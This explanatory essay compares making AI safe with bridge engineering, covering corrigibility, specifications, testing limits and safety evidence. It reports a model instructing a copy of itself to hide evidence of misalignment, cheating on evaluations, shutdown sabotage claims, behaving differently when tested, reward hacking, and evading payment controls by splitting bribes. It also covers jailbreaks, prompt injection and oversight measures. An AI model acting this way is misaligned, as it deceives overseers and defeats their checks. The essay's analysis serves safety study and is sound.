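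Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which calls for a halt to the development of superhuman AI. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a post based on the book's online resources, describes corrigibility as a "safety net that lets us iterate", because developers can improve a flawed system only if it allows them to. But corrigibility has to hold in situations the system did not meet in training and at levels of ability no earlier system had reached. Several of the worst bridge collapses happened because designers relied on a method beyond the range in which it had worked. A designer whose bridge fell could still study the wreckage and build another, but someone whose AI system resists correction may not get a second attempt.

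In the debate, Pinker denied that an intelligent system must protect itself. He said that his iPhone does nothing to stop him from dropping it into a toilet, and that nobody would buy one that cried and refused orders as its battery ran down. He also said that a bee dies when it stings because evolution designed it to protect the colony. He is right that intelligence does not imply self-preservation. However, the phone doesn't plan, and the bee fits the argument he was attacking, which is that survival matters as a means to a goal. A system that values survival only for that reason will give it up when dying serves the goal better. The warehouse system would also let the operators switch it off if that somehow meant more parcels were shipped.

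Russell's solution is to build a system that is uncertain about what people want. If its operators try to switch it off, it can treat this as evidence that it was about to do something they would dislike, which gives it a reason to let them. Russell admitted that this approach can also fail. People's preferences change, and such a system might change them in ways that make them easier to satisfy. He had no complete account of which influences on preferences would be acceptable.

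Max Harms, another researcher who works on corrigibility, thinks current training makes resistance more likely because it rewards models for persisting, gathering resources and not being shut down. In an interview that Wilbin introduces on the Effective Altruism Forum, Harms proposes training models to accept human control as their sole objective, because any other value might give them a reason to resist. This would remove a conflict of goals, but the model would have no objection of its own to a harmful order, so it would be safe only if the people controlling it gave safe orders.

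So far there is little evidence that models resist correction to protect their goals. In 2025, the research group Palisade reported that an AI model had sabotaged its shutdown mechanism. When the AI researcher Neel Nanda investigated, he found that the models in such tests were mostly confused about what they were supposed to do. The incidents that OpenAI shared with METR are harder to dismiss. In some of them, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

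METR was somewhat reassured that this behaviour was so open, because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. It said it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to evade detection. An inspector who finds fewer cracks in a bridge after a repair doesn't have to consider this possibility, because a bridge can't learn to hide its cracks.

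METR published this assessment under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve the post. METR says it did not change its conclusions in response to OpenAI's review, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### Tools and weak agents

Pinker answered that engineers should build "tools that solve specific problems" instead of systems that pursue general goals by any means. He conceded that such systems would be dangerous, and that he had perhaps overestimated the AI community's common sense. He also argued that people and the physical world are unpredictable, which makes failures hard to foresee but would make it just as hard for a machine to outwit everybody.

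Pinker's advice to build limited tools is sound, and plenty of useful AI follows it. But giving a system a specific problem doesn't by itself make it a safe tool. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for answers where it wasn't supposed to, even though each of METR's tasks was a specific problem. A program that can only return the shape of a protein is safe largely because it can't do anything else. A model that is given a narrow coding task and can run commands and read files has many more ways to succeed, some of them forbidden. Developers who follow Pinker's advice would have to limit what a system can do as well as what they ask of it. But customers pay for agents partly because they can do a lot without help.

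Grace questions an earlier step in the argument, the description of future systems as "goal-directed". The most alarming conclusions apply to utility maximisers, which always take whatever action best serves a fixed measure of value. No physical system can do this perfectly, because the computation is intractable. Even an ordinary thermostat pushes a room towards 68 degrees. A clever one might also control the windows, and one that came close to maximising would upgrade the house, pay for research and build a mining empire to keep the room at 68. Grace thinks a large range of useful systems, which she calls weak pseudo-agents, may lie near the modest end of this spectrum.

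Grace imagines a robot that tidies a house by following a huge number of "if this, then that" rules. It tidies reliably, but it does not look for new and strange ways to do so, and nothing in it pushes it to become more like a maximiser. She also thinks that if maximisers tend to cause trouble, customers will often prefer something less ambitious, just as many employers prefer staff who follow rules to staff who promote the company's success in unforeseen ways. She adds that companies would still choose more agency than is good for society, because some of the damage would fall on other people.

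Her argument is a useful check on the inference from "has a goal" to "will try to control everything", but part of it is dated. In one of her more hopeful scenarios, written in 2022, people mostly want systems that turn one input into one output, such as a description into a picture. By 2026 companies were selling agents that carry out long tasks on their own. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating also looks rather like a search for strange ways to reach a goal, something her tidying robot would not attempt. The model may still be a weak pseudo-agent that learned a collection of tricks in training and applies them when a task looks suitable. METR's results can't show which description is right, but the model's scores need correcting either way.

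### Wrong goals or a hot mess

A group that includes researchers from Anthropic has tried to measure how far AI failures resemble the pursuit of a wrong goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. Suppose the right answer is 10. One model always answers 13, so its squared error of 9 is all bias. Another answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half. Its squared error is also 9, but its average answer is correct, so the error is all variance. Hägele and colleagues call variance divided by total error the "error-incoherence". It is 0 for the first model, which looks as if it were aiming at the wrong target, and 1 for the second, which is erratic.

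The researchers gave each question repeatedly to Anthropic's Sonnet 4, two of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models and the Qwen3 family, usually collecting at least 30 answers. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. This was partly because harder questions need more thought, but it also held within a single question, where longer answers were less consistent than shorter ones even though they were about as accurate.

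The larger Qwen3 models failed more consistently than the smaller ones on easy questions, but as erratically or more so on the hardest questions, although that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

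From this the researchers predict that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, but is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. That would support the comparison with bridge building, since safety engineers have long experience with accidents. One remedy they tested, averaging several attempts at the same question, reduced variance without affecting bias. This helps little once an agent has deleted a file or sent a payment, because it can't undo the action and try again.

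Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error due to variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. If bias² falls from 60 to 4 and variance from 40 to 16, the total error falls from 100 to 20, but the share due to variance doubles from 40 to 80 per cent. The remaining bias can still do harm when variance makes up most of the error, particularly if people trust the better model with more important work.

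The study has a larger limitation, which Hägele and colleagues acknowledge. They believe the objectives in their tasks were not seriously wrong, since a multiple-choice question has a definite right answer. They worry that if the training objective is wrong, the resulting bias would come to dominate as models became more capable, because better training makes a model follow the objective more closely. They conclude that their results make research on reward hacking and badly specified goals relatively more important. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating belongs in this category. It used different tricks on different tasks, so its methods were inconsistent, but they all served to improve its score.

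### Most possible bridges would fall

Most possible goals would leave little room for people if a powerful enough system pursued them, so some people worry that disaster is the default outcome. People who argue about AI safety online have answered this with a comparison to bridges. Most possible bridge designs would collapse at once, but newly finished bridges almost always stay up because engineers don't choose designs at random. AI developers don't choose objectives at random either.

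This answer works against an argument that only counts possibilities. It is weaker against the calculation with 10,000 plans, which starts from an objective that the makers chose carefully and got slightly wrong. Another participant in the discussion objected that the bet is safe only because somebody knows how to design a bridge that stands, and nobody can yet do the equivalent for a very powerful AI system. A third pointed out that people built bridges for thousands of years without exact models, and that those bridges fell down quite often. The builders of the American bridges that fell in the 1880s had not chosen their designs at random, and most presumably expected their bridges to stand.

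## Can an AI system be specified and tested as a bridge is?

A modern engineer has much better reason than the bridge builders of the 1880s to expect a new bridge to stand, because she can state what it has to do, calculate whether it will do it, and check the calculation against measurements. In 2021 Joshua Achiam, a safety researcher at OpenAI, complained on Twitter that people who worry about AI causing human extinction had rejected the safety practices of other fields. He counted himself among these people, but he expected AI to turn out safe if developers did what other professional engineers do, and he called the rejection "one of the dumbest mistakes" that smart people had ever made. In 2022 he added that the field needed to "actually write a damn specification". He meant hundreds of pages stating, for each area of use, how a system should behave and how much error people would tolerate.

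Steven Byrnes, one of the people Achiam was arguing with, replied in February 2026 with *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Before turning to AI safety, Byrnes spent about five years as a physicist at an engineering firm, where colleagues built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and a sensor for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. He was not on those teams and doesn't claim to be an expert, but he saw how they worked.

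Byrnes introduced Achiam as OpenAI's head of mission alignment. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that soon afterwards the company moved the team's seven employees elsewhere and made Achiam its "chief futurist". Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that he had left OpenAI by August 2026.

### What reliable engineering requires

The teams Byrnes watched began by establishing exactly what their product should do in every situation they cared about. A bridge designer can do this in a few lines. The bridge must stay up, and it must not sway by more than a stated amount under a stated traffic load and wind. Developers can specify some of a present-day chatbot's behaviour. A multiplication has one right answer, and a company can decide that its model must never explain how to make a nerve agent. But if a woman asks the chatbot whether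 to leave her husband, even its developers may disagree about what a good answer is.

Byrnes's main example is an AI that runs a company. He imagines an owner who wants an AI to make $250 billion the way Jeff Bezos did, by founding an innovative business and continuing to expand it. Nobody gave Bezos a specification in 1994. Nobody could have written instructions then for running Amazon's business of renting out computing power over the internet, because no such business existed. An owner who could write down what the AI should do each day would not need an AI of this kind.

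Engineers also have to know the conditions their product will operate in. Bridge designers can consult wind records and weigh trucks. A chatbot has to handle whatever people type, and some of those people are trying to make it misbehave. Its developers can study past conversations, but users keep asking new things. The AI that runs a company would face customers, rivals and regulators who respond to what it does, and many of the rivals might be AI systems too.

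The third practice is to calculate from the parts how the whole will perform. Bridge designers do this, and they add spare strength and ask for inspections in case a part fails. Chatbot developers cannot yet do it. They can predict fairly well how far a bigger training run will lower the average loss, but they can't infer from the average loss whether the model will give bad advice to a suicidal teenager. If an AI kept learning while it ran a company, its parts would also keep changing.

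Tests then check the calculation. Byrnes stresses that a good test produces many measurements to compare with the predictions, rather than just a pass or fail. Suppose an engineer parks loaded lorries on a new span and expects it to sag by 20 millimetres, but it sags by 31. The bridge has held, but she now knows she has misunderstood something about it and can find out what before it opens. If a chatbot gives acceptable answers to 94 per cent of test questions, its developers learn how often it failed on those questions. They seldom have a calculation that predicted the score, so they can't use the result to check one.

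Even after all this, nobody fully trusts the product until it has passed realistic trials at full scale. Chatbots suit such trials, perhaps better than bridges do, because a company can try a new model on a small share of its users, watch millions of conversations, and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. But a full-scale trial of an AI that runs a company would require letting it run a real one, with employees, debts and contracts.

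Full-scale trials are sometimes impossible in ordinary engineering too. No laboratory could reproduce the sun's atmosphere, so the engineers who built a solar probe's sensor tested it against vibration, radiation, vacuum and heat separately, and it worked the first time. They could rely on those partial tests because they understood the sensor well enough to calculate how it would behave under all the conditions at once.

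Byrnes also describes extensive paperwork, kept so that nothing is missed. Verification compares the product with its specification, and validation compares the specification with what people need, much like Russell's distinction between building a system right and building the right system. The organisation must also investigate its faults and near misses. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), by an engineer from oil refining and chemicals, counts such investigations among the ordinary tasks of reliability engineering, which has been central to industry since just after the Second World War.

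### Why Byrnes wants the practices anyway

Byrnes concludes that nobody can currently apply these practices to an AI that runs a company. Achiam could have called that conclusion alone an excuse for not doing the work, but Byrnes also argues that nothing less would justify trusting such an AI. At some point AI systems will have their first real opportunity to take power irreversibly, and they will have to work correctly that first time, like the sensor near the sun. Byrnes calls the practices the "bare minimum" for making the task very difficult instead of hopeless.

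Byrnes therefore accepts Achiam's standard but thinks the criticism should fall on OpenAI and its competitors. He believes AI companies lack the ability, culture and time for this kind of engineering, and generally don't much want to do it. He also admits that he doesn't know how anyone would do it, but guesses that the specification would have to describe the AI's motivation or disposition instead of its particular actions.

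Byrnes anticipates a reasonable reply from Achiam's side, that if AI improves gradually, iterative refinement may be enough without any deep understanding. Byrnes compares this to testing whether a nuclear bomb would set fire to the atmosphere by trying a bomb a tenth as powerful, then a fifth, and so on up to full size. Each test would pass until one set fire to the atmosphere and ended the world.

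Small tests are not enough by themselves, but they are useful for checking a theory. Physicists in the 1940s worried about igniting the atmosphere, so they calculated whether burning air would lose heat faster than it gained it. Someone with such a calculation could learn a lot from a small bomb, because its measurements would show whether the theory was right. AI developers can run small tests, but they have no comparable calculation to check against the results.

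### What AI companies already specify

One reader of Byrnes's article agreed with him about AGI but explained why many people would not. Much of the safety work on today's chatbots is writing a very long specification of how the model should respond when someone asks how to make a biological weapon, asks for medical advice or asks whether it is conscious. The specification grows as the models improve, and so far this method seems to work tolerably well. People who trust present trends more than abstract arguments may expect it to keep working.

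OpenAI's document is the Model Spec, first published in 2024. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes its central "chain of command", which settles conflicts between instructions from OpenAI, from developers who build products on its models, and from users. A few hard rules come first, and neither developers nor users can override them. Most are prohibitions, such as the rule against helping anyone make a bomb. Below them are defaults, which the model follows unless someone asks for something else. For example, the model isn't abusive by default, but a user can have it insult him for fun.

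The Model Spec also covers agents, which often have to fill in details that the user left out. It gives general guidance rather than a list of every permitted action. The model should avoid irreversible steps where it can, keep its actions in proportion to the task, and spare people bad surprises, while still getting the work done. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) distinguishes harm caused by a model's mistakes from harm caused by obeying a harmful instruction. Caution about side effects helps with mistakes, while harmful instructions may call for a refusal.

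OpenAI's Model Spec is quite close to what Achiam asked for in 2022, except that he also wanted error tolerances, which an engineer would require in a bridge specification. The Model Spec states what OpenAI's models should do but, unlike the American bridge code, does not limit how often they may fail to do it.

The larger difference is in how the document affects the product. A bridge designer calculates the size of each girder from the specification. OpenAI describes the Model Spec as "an interface, not an implementation", written mainly for people to read. It usually sets the document up to three months ahead of its models' current behaviour, then trains the models towards it. OpenAI acknowledges that they fall short because training can lag behind a change in the rules or accidentally teach behaviour that breaks them, and can't cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers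 in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently when the situation changes.

To find such gaps, OpenAI published a set of test scenarios that covers as many of the Model Spec's statements as it could with a few examples each. OpenAI reports that newer models comply better than older ones, and that most of the improvement is real, though a small part comes from judging the older models by rules it wrote later.

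OpenAI compares its document to a constitution, which needs courts to interpret it because it can't foresee every case. It expects people's trust in AI systems to depend increasingly on dispositions that explicit rules can't capture, such as respect for the limits of a task, as the systems become more autonomous. This resembles Byrnes's guess about what a specification for AGI would contain. Another reader, who had developed equipment for human spaceflight, asked him whether Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude was a step in that direction. The version Anthropic published in January 2026 relies mainly on values and judgement, with a short list of things the model must never do.

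Writing about dispositions makes the document better suited to an AI that runs a company but harder to test against. Two inspectors with the same gauge will agree on how far a bridge sags, but they may not agree on whether an AI "respected the limits of its task" when it cancelled a supplier's contract that the owner had forgotten about.

### Specifying what must not happen

Several readers thought Byrnes had made the task sound harder than it is. An owner can know what the AI must not do without knowing what it should do every day, and the law already provides a long list of prohibitions. One reader recommended the methods of Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents in complex systems. Her approach is to identify the outcomes nobody wants, then the system states in which they could happen, and to design the system to stay out of those states. For example, if lightning would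 destroy a machine, being outdoors in a thunderstorm is a dangerous state, and engineers should make sure the machine never gets into it.

Suppose an AI runs a company and the owner is afraid that it will pay bribes. It can only do so if it can send money without anyone checking, so she has the bank block every payment above £1,000 until a person approves it. Engineers can specify this rule exactly and test it thoroughly, because it concerns the bank's software and not the AI's intentions.

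Now suppose that an official wants £50,000, and the AI sends him 51 payments of about £980. Byrnes argues that any list of prohibitions has this problem, because a capable system that keeps to the letter of the rules will find loopholes however long the list becomes. If developers could make a system that reliably kept to the spirit of the rules, a single instruction not to do bad things would be enough.

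He argues convincingly about how to make a system behave well, but he overlooks another use of a long list. OpenAI points out that if the only rule were to be helpful and safe, people would have nothing specific to dispute, and the limits would be left to the model. With a list, people outside the company can see what limits it set and object to them. Testers can also use the list to decide what to look for. These are good reasons to write three hundred pages of rules, although they don't ensure that the model follows them.

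Another reader suggested applying reliable engineering to the equipment around the AI, such as a switch that cuts the power to its data centre and is not connected to any network. A switch is simple enough for engineers to understand completely, so they can make it about as dependable as they like. The switch would help only if the AI was still running in that data centre and someone realised in time that it was needed.

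### Billions of tests and one proof

Pinker's confidence that engineers can make AI safe rests heavily on testing. In the debate that the Future of Life Institute recorded in 2020, he said that people should "test the living daylights out of any system" before giving it control over anything. Russell replied that developers could not adequately test even ordinary software, let alone a machine more powerful than the human race. His example was Intel's Pentium chip, which passed billions of tests and still got some arithmetic wrong. Russell said the fault was in multiplication, but the well-known Pentium error, which came to light in 1994, affected division.

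The chip divided numbers with the help of a built-in table, and five entries in the table were missing. Intel estimated that a random division would give a wrong result about once in 9 billion attempts. The chance that 2 billion random tests would all miss such a fault is

(1 − 1/9,000,000,000)^2,000,000,000 ≈ 0.80

So a maker who ran 2 billion tests would have had only about a one in five chance of finding the fault. Testers can improve on this by deliberately choosing difficult cases, but only if they have some idea of where a fault might be.

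The same arithmetic limits what developers can learn from tests of an AI model. A model with a true failure rate of p has a (1 − p)^N chance of getting through N independent tests without a failure. This chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/N. A developer who wants to be 95 per cent confident that a model fails no more often than the bridge code's 2 in 10,000 therefore needs about 15,000 tests without a failure. That is feasible, but a model that failed at exactly this rate in 100 million conversations a day would still fail 20,000 times a day. To show with the same confidence that a failure happens less than once in a billion conversations, the developer would need about 3 billion tests without a failure.

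The reliability formula lets bridge engineers estimate the probability of rare failures from a moderate number of ordinary measurements, so they don't have to break 15,000 girders to show that a design meets its target.

Computer scientists have a more powerful method for some problems, called formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program or circuit meets its specification for every possible input. A proof can cover infinitely many cases at once. For example, n² + n is even for every whole number n, because it equals n × (n + 1), and one of two neighbouring whole numbers must be even. Russell said that formal verification would have caught the Pentium error, and that the error was partly why chip designers now use the method more. He complained that American software engineers still thought of it as "very difficult and very European".

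### Proofs about the world outside the computer

A proof about a chip concerns only what happens inside the chip. For AI, Russell wanted proofs about the system together with its surroundings, since people care about what a system does to the world. He gave Quanta Magazine the example of an air traffic control program. The program is meant to prevent collisions, which depend on the aircraft as well as the code. Engineers can write a very cautious description of what aircraft can do, then prove that the program prevents collisions as long as real aircraft do nothing outside that description.

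Here is a simplified version of such a proof. Suppose the program checks every aircraft's position every 10 seconds, and no aircraft can fly faster than 250 metres per second. Two aircraft heading straight for each other close the gap by at most 500 metres per second, or 5 kilometres between checks. So any two that are more than 5 kilometres apart at one check cannot collide before the next, whatever the weather and whatever the pilots decide. But if a military jet and an airliner can each reach 300 metres per second, the assumption about speed is false. They can close 6 kilometres between checks, so they might collide after starting 5.5 kilometres apart, even though the logic of the proof is correct.

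Engineers can allow for error by assuming a higher top speed and keeping aircraft further apart, although this uses more airspace. For an AI that runs a company, the description of its surroundings would have to include how customers, politicians and other AI systems might respond to its actions. A description narrow enough for engineers to prove something useful will probably omit things that actually happen, while one wide enough to be safe will include so many disasters that they can't prove the AI avoids them. Russell told Pinker that control theorists can already do proofs of this kind for a few simple systems, and that beyond those "they get stuck".

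Russell also mentioned a mathematical limit. Alan Turing showed that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop or run for ever. People can still prove things about particular programs. Russell thought it would be fairly easy to prove that DQN, the system that learned Atari games, could never change its goal of raising the score. If DQN had a robot arm and could reach the console, engineers would also have to prove that it would never tamper with the score display. The hardest case is an AI that rewrites itself, because a proof about today's program may not apply to the rewritten version.

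In 2024 a group of researchers that included Russell and Bengio proposed building AI around such proofs, under the name "guaranteed safe AI". They want developers to supply a mathematical world model and a safety specification, which defines the effects the AI is allowed to have on its surroundings. A verifier must then prove that the AI will keep to the specification according to the world model, or at least prove an upper limit on the probability that it won't. This would give AI developers something like the calculation bridge designers have.

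The proposal has the same weakness as LeCun's guardrails, because its guarantee depends on the world model. It looks most promising for systems with a limited range of action, such as a power grid controller, where engineers know the physics and can measure how well the model fits. An AI that talks to people all day would require a mathematical account of how words change what people do, which nobody has. Byrnes thinks safety researchers who have started work on detailed specifications since 2022 are wasting their time. That seems too harsh a judgment for work on power grids, even if he is right about the company.

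### Warm tracks and cold rain

A load test usually predicts how a bridge will behave in use, partly because a span that holds 400 tonnes will normally hold 300 tonnes placed in the same way. One heavy test therefore covers all the lighter loads. Requests to a chatbot have no such order from lighter to heavier. In 2023, researchers found that GPT-4 often answered harmful requests in Zulu that it refused in English, although translation did not make them any less harmful.

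Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which people trained or tested a system and those in which they use it. It can affect bridges too, as it did the Tacoma Narrows Bridge. But the conditions that matter for a bridge are relatively few, and engineers can measure most of them.

One reader accused Byrnes of rejecting useful engineering because it could not solve everything. The reader argued that nobody objects to making cars reliable just because this won't settle how cars affect society. Developers could likewise make a single response from a language model resist certain kinds of attack 99.99 per cent of the time, and that would be a large part of the solution. Byrnes answered that this was like engineering a car for a warm, dry indoor track at under 10 kilometres an hour. The car might be 99.99 per cent reliable there and fail almost every time at high speed in cold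 rain. He distinguishes reliability, doing a particular thing dependably in familiar conditions, from robustness, continuing to do it when conditions change. He thinks language models are much better at reliability than at robustness.

A little cold rain can matter a lot. Suppose a model fails once in 10,000 familiar cases but once in 10 unfamiliar ones, and that 1 per cent of its real work is unfamiliar. Its overall failure rate is

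0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0011

This is eleven times the rate the developers measured, and about nine-tenths of the failures come from that 1 per cent of the work. If the developers made the model ten times more reliable in familiar cases, they would remove less than a tenth of the failures.

However, the reader's advice is good wherever people can keep the system within set limits. Another contributor to the discussion suggested an AI that only writes mathematical proofs. A separate program can check every proof and reject the wrong ones, however strange the problem is. Like Pinker's other limited tools, such an AI could still be extremely useful.

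A third reader, who had built dependable computer networks, suggested that if one AI in a thousand is untrustworthy, a company could have several of them check each other's work, as banks do with their staff. Suppose five AI reviewers vote on each payment, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of approving a fraudulent one. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least three approve it is about 1 in 100 million. But copies of one model have identical parameters, so a cleverly worded invoice that deceives one will probably deceive the others, and the risk stays near 1 in 1,000. The reviewers would have to differ in whatever causes the mistake, which is hard to arrange when nobody knows what that is.

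A software engineer who had worked on large cloud services told Byrnes that once reliability reaches about 99.9 per cent, each further improvement requires far greater sacrifices than the last. Companies have to spend more money, leave out features that are too complicated to check, and release everything more slowly. The engineer did not expect companies that did this to survive against competitors that refused to.

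### When the product recognises the test

A test is an unusual situation, so a capable model may recognise that it is being tested. This recognition is called evaluation awareness, and it may change how the model behaves. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent in an experimental training run.

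Suppose a model does something forbidden in 5 per cent of real cases, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 2 per cent of tests, the developers will measure a rate of 4.9 per cent. If it recognises 20.6 per cent, they will measure about 4.0 per cent, which is still close enough to the true rate that nobody would be badly misled. If it recognised 95 per cent, they would measure 0.25 per cent and might reasonably believe they had almost solved the problem, although the model would be no safer.

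The example assumes the worst about what a model does when it recognises a test. A model can carry on as before, so the 20.6 per cent is not a rate of cheating. Tests of very serious misbehaviour tend to have contrived plots, because testers can't wait for a model to get a real chance to sabotage a power station. The model may therefore recognise those tests more often than average. It could also mistake a real situation for a test, and might then attack a computer network that it would otherwise have left alone.

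Engineers outside AI have already encountered products that behave differently when tested. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that detected an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by driving the cars with measuring equipment on board. People had written the software, so investigators could find it and prosecutors could ask who had ordered it. A trained model can develop the ability to spot a test without anyone having asked for it, and there may be no separate piece of code to remove.

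Developers can copy the West Virginia researchers by observing models in real use and building tests from real tasks. This works well for a chatbot, because most of its failures are small and the developer can correct them afterwards. If an AI runs a company, observers might not see its true behaviour until it does serious harm, such as emptying the company's bank account.

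## Have more capable AI systems also been safer?

An AI that runs a company is still hypothetical, but people have been using chatbots since 2022 and agents for several years, so there is now evidence to test the predictive claim. If competent engineers make AI safe as a normal part of their work, each generation of models should do no more harm than the last, even though it is more capable.

The record so far is mixed. Developers have become quite good at reducing faults they know about and can measure. But in 2026 some of the most capable models broke into other people's computers during tests, and one developer had overlooked warning signs for weeks beforehand.

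### What raters preferred in 2022

The best early evidence that a safer model could also be a better product came from OpenAI. Its language model GPT-3 predicted text well but often failed to do what users asked, because the most likely continuation of a request isn't always an answer. Given "Write a poem about frogs", it might add more homework questions instead of writing the poem.

OpenAI's researchers trained versions of GPT-3 to follow instructions and called them InstructGPT. People first wrote good answers for the model to imitate. Raters then compared different answers to the same request, and the researchers trained a second network, called a reward model, to predict the raters' choices. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

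1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give A an even chance, and a lead of one point gives it a 73 per cent chance. Finally, the researchers trained the language model to write answers that the reward model scored highly.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. In these raters' judgement, the extra training improved the answers more than making the model about 135 times bigger did. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters chose InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time, give or take 3 points. GPT-3 did better when the request included a few worked examples, but raters still chose InstructGPT over it 71 per cent of the time, give or take 4 points.

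The result supports the predictive claim because it gave a company a plain commercial reason to make its models do what users intend. But the raters only chose the answer they preferred. They could easily tell whether a poem was about frogs, but not always whether a confidently worded paragraph about drug doses was right. A model that follows instructions better will also follow harmful ones better, unless its trainers teach it to refuse them. InstructGPT was closer to alignment in Christiano's sense, which concerns what the operator wants, but we can learn little from the experiment about harm to people outside the conversation, like the children on the school street.

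### Improvements that come with capability

Some kinds of safety may improve without any safety work. For example, a model that knows more will tend to say fewer false things. *Safetywashing* (2024) examined how common this is by comparing dozens of chat models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. It checked whether safety scores rose with general capability and with the computing power used in training. Scores on many of the safety benchmarks were highly correlated with capability.

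Suppose four models score 40, 55, 70 and 85 on general capability. On a truthfulness benchmark they score 45, 52, 61 and 70, and on a test of refusing harmful requests they score 80, 62, 83 and 66. A simple way to compare two rankings of n models is the rank correlation

1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings. Truthfulness puts the models in the same order as capability, so every d is zero and the correlation is 1. For refusals, the differences are 2, 1, 1 and 2, their squares add up to 10, and the correlation is 1 − 60/60, or zero. A developer who trains a fifth, more capable model can expect a good truthfulness score without working on truthfulness, but can't expect the same for refusals.

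The researchers use "safetywashing" to mean misrepresenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. Their finding partly supports Pinker, since it suggests that ordinary engineering delivers some of what safety researchers want. But a benchmark whose scores rise automatically with capability can't show whether developers are dealing with the problems that capability gains don't fix. The researchers add that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good. Scores assigned at random would also have a correlation near zero.

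Since then, developers have made progress on at least one problem that takes deliberate work, which is making models resist attempts to get round their safety rules. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for "universal jailbreaks", which are general methods of getting round the rules. According to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published by the UK's technology department (DSIT) in December 2025, the time AISI's testers needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, a roughly 40-fold increase. They still found a way round the protections of every system they tested.

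Models also have to resist prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the flagship model it released in September, reports a 99.79 per cent success rate against such attacks, up from 96.23 per cent, which means the failure rate fell by a factor of about 18. An attacker who made 100 independent attempts would previously have had about a 98 per cent chance of getting through at least once, and would now have about a 19 per cent chance. This is a large improvement, but a 19 per cent chance is still high if the model can read your email and send money.

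Such gains do not always last. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's statement that two later models had become worse at resisting jailbreaks. OpenAI responded by adjusting which high-risk requests the models refuse.

### Ten known faults

A more recent experiment, in which AI agents did the safety engineering, also supports the predictive claim. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten faults in small open-weight models. The faults included agreeing with a user's false belief (sycophancy), stating falsehoods despite having the correct information, following instructions hidden in a document, and reward hacking.

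Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the research literature, choose a training method, apply it for about half an hour on one chip, and see how the model scored on three to five benchmarks. It then posted the result for the other agents to read and tried something else. Chen and colleagues scored each benchmark by the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

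(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.7 has closed a quarter of the gap to a perfect score. The researchers combined the benchmarks using the geometric mean, which for three numbers is the cube root of their product. If a method closes 0.9 of the gap on one benchmark, 0.6 on another and nothing on a third, the ordinary average is 0.5 but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore couldn't score well by neglecting one benchmark, the way the website in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example neglected well-being. This protects only the benchmarks included in the mean, so the researchers also kept one benchmark hidden from the agents, and rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

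For all ten faults, the agents' top method improved the model's score on the hidden benchmark. The methods also worked on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size of the originals, and mostly worked in simulated conversations designed to provoke the fault. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose their own methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human one for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

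Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts, and the highest of many noisy scores is partly due to luck. But an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers paid people $150 an hour.

The agents mitigated sycophancy but did not fix it. In two runs, the complete system closed 23.3 and 29.4 per cent of the gap, which is worth having at $4 an hour.

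The researchers also tried a harder case, in which the agent was slightly less capable than the model it was correcting. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to correct, one that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 raised the model's score on a simulated audit to 65 per cent in about 60 hours, using only about 2,400 training examples. The version Anthropic released scored 72 per cent.

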